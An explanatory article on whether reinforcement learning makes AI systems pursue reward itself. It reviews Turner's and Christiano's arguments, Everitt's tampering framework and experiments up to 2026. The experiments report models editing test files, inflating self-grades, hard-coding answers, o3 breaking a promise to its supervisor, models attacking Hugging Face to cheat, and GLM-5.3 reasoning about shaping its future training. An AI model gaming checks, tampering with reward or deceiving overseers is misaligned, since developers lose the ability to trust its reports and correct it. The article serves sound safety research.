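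### Would training favour reward-seekers?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in the comments to Turner's 2022 essay. He argued that in a system that understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the system's parameters, should therefore select the reward-seeking policy over time. Unless designers take extraordinary care, reward and task completion will differ in ordinary training, and each difference gives the reward-seeking policy an advantage, even if the system never happens to find a reward button.

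Christiano also asked why Turner's reasoning would not apply to GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 began with no grasp of what words mean, yet training produced computations that depend on meaning. Likewise, an agent that starts with no thoughts about reward may still develop them. Christiano thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human brains don't seem to be pure RL systems. He accepted that his argument was not a proof.

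Turner answered that an update should mostly draw on features the network was already using when it acted. An agent rewarded for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls, so training will build features for both. It has no similar need to represent the location in computer memory that stores its reward. He added that a reflective agent could influence its own training. Suppose an agent has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and keep wanting raspberries.

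Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre. They argued that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, so a planning agent should get the blueberry. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would do so, but reported no experiment. A third participant defended Turner, arguing that a learned value function steers such an agent's behaviour and can differ from the reward it was trained on.

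Christiano's argument is strong when reward and task differ in many training cases, but it doesn't apply when they always coincide. It also supports goals other than reward. A programming system that has learned to satisfy whatever the tests check will score higher than one that only tries to write good code, even if it doesn't aim for the score itself. So selection pressure is a good reason to expect specification gaming, but a weaker reason to expect the preference in Turner's definition.

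Steven Byrnes, who studies RL and the brain, took a position between the two. He wrote that after a few examples in which reward and task go together, a system might come to pursue the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. He preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a later forum post, narrows the claim similarly. The weaker claim is easier to defend but gives designers less reassurance.

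### How much depends on the algorithm

In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and a widely used successor, PPO. A model-free algorithm does not build an explicit model of its environment to plan with. Turner later explained that the note describes what the essay analysed, and that he thinks the lesson applies more widely.

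Turner's objection is harder to apply to systems that combine learning with search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a trained network to evaluate positions. One commenter argued that it optimises reward, since it picks moves by their estimated chance of winning. Turner disagreed, because the trained network plays extremely well without the search and so supplies most of the program's skill. In his view, what matters most is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it is running. By that test, a system that writes many answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score is optimising reward when it chooses the answer, and Everitt's analysis applies directly.

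The writer Gwern Branwen objected that restricting the claim to model-free methods does not help, because such a method can produce a network that plans. He described a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever. A second network has memory, receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained in the same way while the reward occasionally moves between levers. After a move, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are fixed. REINFORCE has therefore produced a network that tracks reward and adapts to get more of it.

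This shows that the training algorithm alone does not determine what the trained network does. Everitt and Hutter anticipated this point in 2018, when they noted that a model-free agent may implicitly model its environment while learning which actions are valuable. It is less clear that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward. To apply his definition, an experimenter would need a task that the network could complete without getting reward, and a way for it to get reward without completing the task.

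### Was the point already known?

Several researchers replied that Turner's point was not new. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider trained models that are themselves optimisers, and ask how a model's objective will differ from the loss function that trained it. Chris van Merwijk commented on Turner's essay that the basic idea was already in that paper. Evan Hubinger added that the paper says explicitly that nobody knows how to produce an agent that really optimises a specified reward function. Eric Drexler had also written in 2019 that rewards in RL guide training and are not "sources of value to agents".

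Turner replied that Hubinger and colleagues still call the reward function the "base objective", as though it were a goal that the trained model might or might not adopt. He thinks of it as a schedule of updates rather than any kind of goal. Van Merwijk considered this a difference in terminology, since both sides describe the same mechanism.

The earlier work weakens Turner's claim to originality but strengthens his case against applying Everitt's results directly to trained systems. Everitt and Hutter, in their tampering paper, also from 2019, set aside the question of which objective a trained system ends up with. Turner gives one answer, which is more definite than the one Hubinger's group gave.

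Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had overcorrected. He agreed that reward shapes a system's motivations without defining them, but argued that the reward function is still designers' most powerful tool for shaping them. If so, work on better reward functions is worthwhile even if no system ever maximises one.

### Turner's later concessions and forecast

By 2025, language models were often cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, answers that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. One is gaming the specification, as when a model writes the expected answers to a test into its code. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and his 2022 claim was only about this. He thinks the claim still holds, citing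 among other evidence an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely rewrote its own reward function.

Turner does retract one argument. In 2022 he reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only early in training, when the system would not yet know what reward was. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its RL begins. Turner noted at the time that he had not analysed this case.

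Turner now thinks reward optimisation is likelier than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

- Models may learn from their training text the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and act on it once they take themselves to be clever AIs.
- It has turned out to be easier than he expected to give a model chosen priorities, and reward could be one of them. A developer could simply instruct the model to pursue it.
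- Because models understand the concept of reward before RL starts, RL can strengthen any reward-seeking thoughts they already have.

The second reason concerns reward optimizers built on purpose, so it adds little to the concern that one could arise by accident. The third is more damaging to the original argument. In the pizza example, training strengthened thoughts about friends and food because the person was having them. A language model's reasoning may well include how its grader will score it, and training could strengthen that reasoning in the same way.

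Turner still predicts that RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system, given a clear choice between doing the task and getting more reward without doing it, chooses the reward in over 70% of cases, across varied tasks. The system would have to learn this preference through standard RL, without being told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

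A second forecast is about whether the cause would be RL itself or imitation of what the model has read. The result would count if it recurred in a model trained without text about AI, if it persisted after researchers had reliably removed the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or if a credible analysis traced the behaviour to RL alone.

The last condition of Turner's main forecast is less clear than Everitt's categories in at least one case. One commenter mentioned an AI that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. In Everitt's terms, that would make this input tampering, a form of reward tampering. Under Turner's condition, overwriting the timer could count as deceiving the process that assigns reward, or as an unintended way of completing the task, which he excludes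 as specification gaming.

A model's motive is also hard to establish. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else. It may also value reward for its own sake, and its written reasoning does not reliably show which.

One commenter on Turner's essay suggests that the evidence counts against pure reward optimizers but in favour of a looser kind of "fitness-seeker". The commenter describes o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as wanting to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intend, but doubts that it would short-circuit its own reward. Others asked whether the difference matters in practice, since both kinds of system would cheat. Another participant answered that it affects what developers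 should work on, because if they were confident that a system aimed at reward, they could worry less about which goal training had given it and more about protecting the reward function.

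## What experiments on trained systems show about tampering

Turner's forecast requires a system that both interferes with its reward and prefers reward to the task. Most experiments test only part of this. A system can tamper without aiming at reward, because training may happen to strengthen an action that corrupts the reward. It can also game a task without interfering with the scoring. A system that aims at reward may never tamper if it can get enough reward by pleasing its grader.

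In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. Turner reports that the model modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials, and he reads this as support for his view. But the low rate alone doesn't show whether the model had no interest in reward, didn't know how to change the function, or didn't notice the opportunity.

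### When training rewards the tampering

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) made tampering as easy as possible. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of the answer's quality. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news stories in one sentence.

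On one of Everitt's diagrams, the two conditions would differ by a single arrow from grade to reward. Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best policy when that arrow is present and tampering always gives the maximum reward. Suppose tampering always gives a reward of 1, working on the task gives at most r, which is less than 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. An agent that always tampers gets 1/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that works on the task for one step and then does whatever is best gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Always tampering therefore gets at least 1 − r more, however much the agent values future rewards.

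The effect was largest on the summaries. When the models' own grades were the reward, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. The models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades were the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grades did not affect reward, so the models were badly overconfident even without an incentive to cheat. The incentive accounts for the remaining 0.37, and some of that probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

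This is input tampering in Everitt's sense, because an intact reward function receives a false number. But the models didn't have to discover the channel, since giving a grade was part of their task. The result is also little evidence about motive, because Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE, which makes high grades more likely whether or not the network represents reward at all. Turner's account of training also predicts this outcome, and it predicts the same for a robot that finds its reward button too early.

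Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting the total reward makes tampering harmless, using small RL agents in two mazes. In the main maze, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three "needs" that grow over time, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" is the sum of their squares. At every step the agent gets a bonus equal to the fall in its drive, or a penalty if the drive rises. Over an episode these amounts add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can never total more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

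Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero, which is also input tampering. Agents without the action learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, and agents with it did so in 2 of 80. In the second maze, the counts were 20 of 20 without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

An ideal agent would not have failed in this way. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main maze and found that an agent could tamper once or twice, finish the task, and get a total return of at least 1.46. An agent that never finishes cannot get more than 0.75, and the trained agents got about 0.7. The trained agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the tamper action less often than a random agent would. Metoyer therefore says that these agents fail to learn the task, and cautions against saying that they learn to tamper.

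Everitt and Hutter's method of reasoning from the optimal policy would have predicted that the agents would tamper a little and still complete the task. The result supports Turner's point that optimal policies can be a poor guide to trained ones, but it isn't reassuring, because access to the reward channel prevented these agents from learning even though they showed no sign of aiming at reward. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, the agent learned the task in all 20 runs, which Metoyer had not expected. With a penalty of 0.01, it did so in only 3. Such a penalty is simple to apply in a maze where the designer knows which action tampers, but the designers Everitt has in mind usually don't know which actions do.

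The same study found that some agents without the tamper action gamed their reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. In the main maze, 18 of 20 agents did this when needs grew quickly, and none did when needs grew slowly. In the second maze, no agent was still doing it persistently at the end of training. In the runs with the fastest-growing needs, the habit lowered the agents' overall reward because their other two needs stayed high.

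### Editing the tests

Turner wrote in 2025 that almost all the cheating observed in language models was specification gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides a way to check this. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the test cases and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit every file, so they could game the tests by writing the expected answers into their code, or tamper by changing the tests.

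On the 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded expected answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. Only Gemini modified the testing script, in one run, and its solution to that problem was correct anyway. Gemini also deleted the test script in 3.4% of runs, but Gabor and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking, because its solutions were correct and it had probably learned to clean up its own test files.

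The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the stated rules. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice, but none of them modified the tests. Across all the problems, there were thirteen cases of hard-coding and one modified test, which fits Turner's description well. However, the agents ran on 2025 models, and nine problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

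Whether the one edit was tampering depends on how strictly one applies Everitt's definition. The agent changed the testing script, which functions as a reward function. But a benchmark run delivers no training reward, so the edit could not raise any reward the model would receive. At most, it reveals a habit the model may have acquired when similar tests did determine its reward.

Evidence from training is clearer. The safety organisation Redwood Research trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded solutions that passed unit tests. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, both models learned to edit the test files. Since those files determined the reward, this was reward-function tampering by Everitt's definition. Turner's description therefore doesn't cover every case, although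 Redwood's setup left the files editable, which a more secure setup might not have done.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models on a range of hackable coding environments and found that the hacking carried over to environments with a different structure. Models can also learn to hack from supervised training, without RL. In Countdown-Code, an environment from Lu Wang and colleagues (2026), a model can either solve a maths problem or manipulate the program that checks its answer. Models learned to manipulate the checker from supervised training on example solutions, even when only a small fraction of the examples cheated. This result bears on Turner's second forecast, about whether reward optimisation would come from RL or from imitation.

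### Acting on beliefs about what gets rewarded

A model that edits tests may be pursuing reward, or it may only have learned a trick. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a way to tell the difference. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, written as though some claim about the grader were true. They could not just state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly. The documents described those preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

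Each measurement used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader prefers one thing and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The preferences have to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too, and act on it for their sake.

To check the method, the team trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations it rated the version trained to please users as slightly closer to the grader than to users. The team thinks this happened because that version had learned its preference less firmly.

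Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to saved versions of o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

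The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected would score well.

The team also tested style choices, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the late version favored the grader more strongly than the early one did, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. There was little change when the conflict was between two other authorities. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

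Redwood's test-editing models also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the original models did. The team measured how much a model's choice between two ways of writing a loop shifted with the grader's supposed preference. After the training that taught the models to edit tests, the shift grew from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the team concludes that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

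This is the most direct evidence that RL can make a model act on its beliefs about reward, and it counts against a strong reading of Turner's 2022 essay. But it doesn't show that the models are reward optimizers in his sense. When o3 broke its promise, it also completed the task, so it never had to choose between the reward and the task. Following a grader's preference about quotation marks doesn't interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also say their method cannot distinguish a model that values reward for itself from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid modification. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

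Turner conceded in 2025 that RL could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. Højmark and colleagues collect evidence that such thoughts are common. The early and late versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts on evaluations designed to bring out such thoughts. Models can also reason this way without writing it down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

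Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, tested something closer to the choice in Turner's definition. They trained language models with RL in MoneyWorld, an artificial setting that displays a payoff such as a balance or a score. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, including in domains they had not trained on. When Che and Wu moved the payoff to different actions, the models switched to those actions. A model that otherwise always took the safe action took an unsafe one when the displayed payoff was attached to it, and returned to the safe one when they hid the display.

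These models resemble Gwern Branwen's lever-pulling network, which follows the reward wherever it moves. They pursued a number instead of the task, as a reward optimizer would, but they didn't try to change the number or the process that produced it. Che and Wu also built an environment that rewarded following the display, so their result shows that RL can create this preference, but not how often ordinary training does.

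### Does tampering grow with capability?

Everitt and Hutter expected in their tampering paper that a sufficiently capable agent would get around most defences. If they are right, tampering should become more common as systems improve, other things being equal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a review of recent evidence, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often.

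The methods have become more sophisticated. Early systems exploited simple scoring errors, as the boat in the lagoon did. By 2026, agents that could not find answers on the open web looked for a test's source code, and tried other routes when developers blocked that one. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. In July, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

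Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites a study by the software company Cursor in which stronger models generally cheated more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gave a similar result, but with Claude as the exception. A third study, SpecBench, found less cheating among more capable models. Gabor and colleagues saw no clear trend over time across all their models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that the decline may only mean that newer models find the same problems easier and would still cheat on harder ones. Rogero reports other cases in which models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions.

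None of this tests Everitt and Hutter's expectation directly, because the review covers reward hacking in general. Stealing an answer key, even through a cyberattack, is specification gaming in Everitt's terms, since the scoring still works as designed. Rogero does quote OpenAI models in training that planned to make a verification step always report success. That would be tampering if the step determined their reward.

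One explanation for the mixed results on frequency is compatible with Everitt's argument. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it can also solve more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating on those tasks. Everitt's argument assumes that tampering yields more reward than doing the task, but an honest solution to an easy coding problem with sound tests already gets full marks.

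### Reasoning about future training

Everitt also described agents that interfere with the reward process to keep their goals rather than to get more reward. There is now some evidence of related reasoning in a language model. Højmark and Newman (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026) were reading transcripts from standard evaluations when they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its actions will shape later models. For example, it reasons that a bad action could be reinforced and so become more likely in future, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

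GLM-5.3 seems to believe that its developers want the goals it is protecting. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well in training to preserve its goals and then pursuing them after release. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit developed from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about graders during RL.

The comparison with Everitt's TI-considering agent, which avoids the user to protect its reward function, is an interpretation, not one of Højmark and Newman's findings. Like that agent, GLM-5.3 treats its future behaviour as something its present actions affect. But it leaves the reward process alone and only chooses which actions to take during training. This makes it more like Turner's raspberry-loving agent, which stays out of the blueberry maze.

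The comparison also shows a limit of Everitt's remedy. In his framework, designers can make an agent TI-ignoring by changing the objective it plans with, which removes its reason to protect its goals. Developers of a language model have no such objective to edit, so they would have to train the reasoning away, and a model that thinks about its training could reason about that training too.
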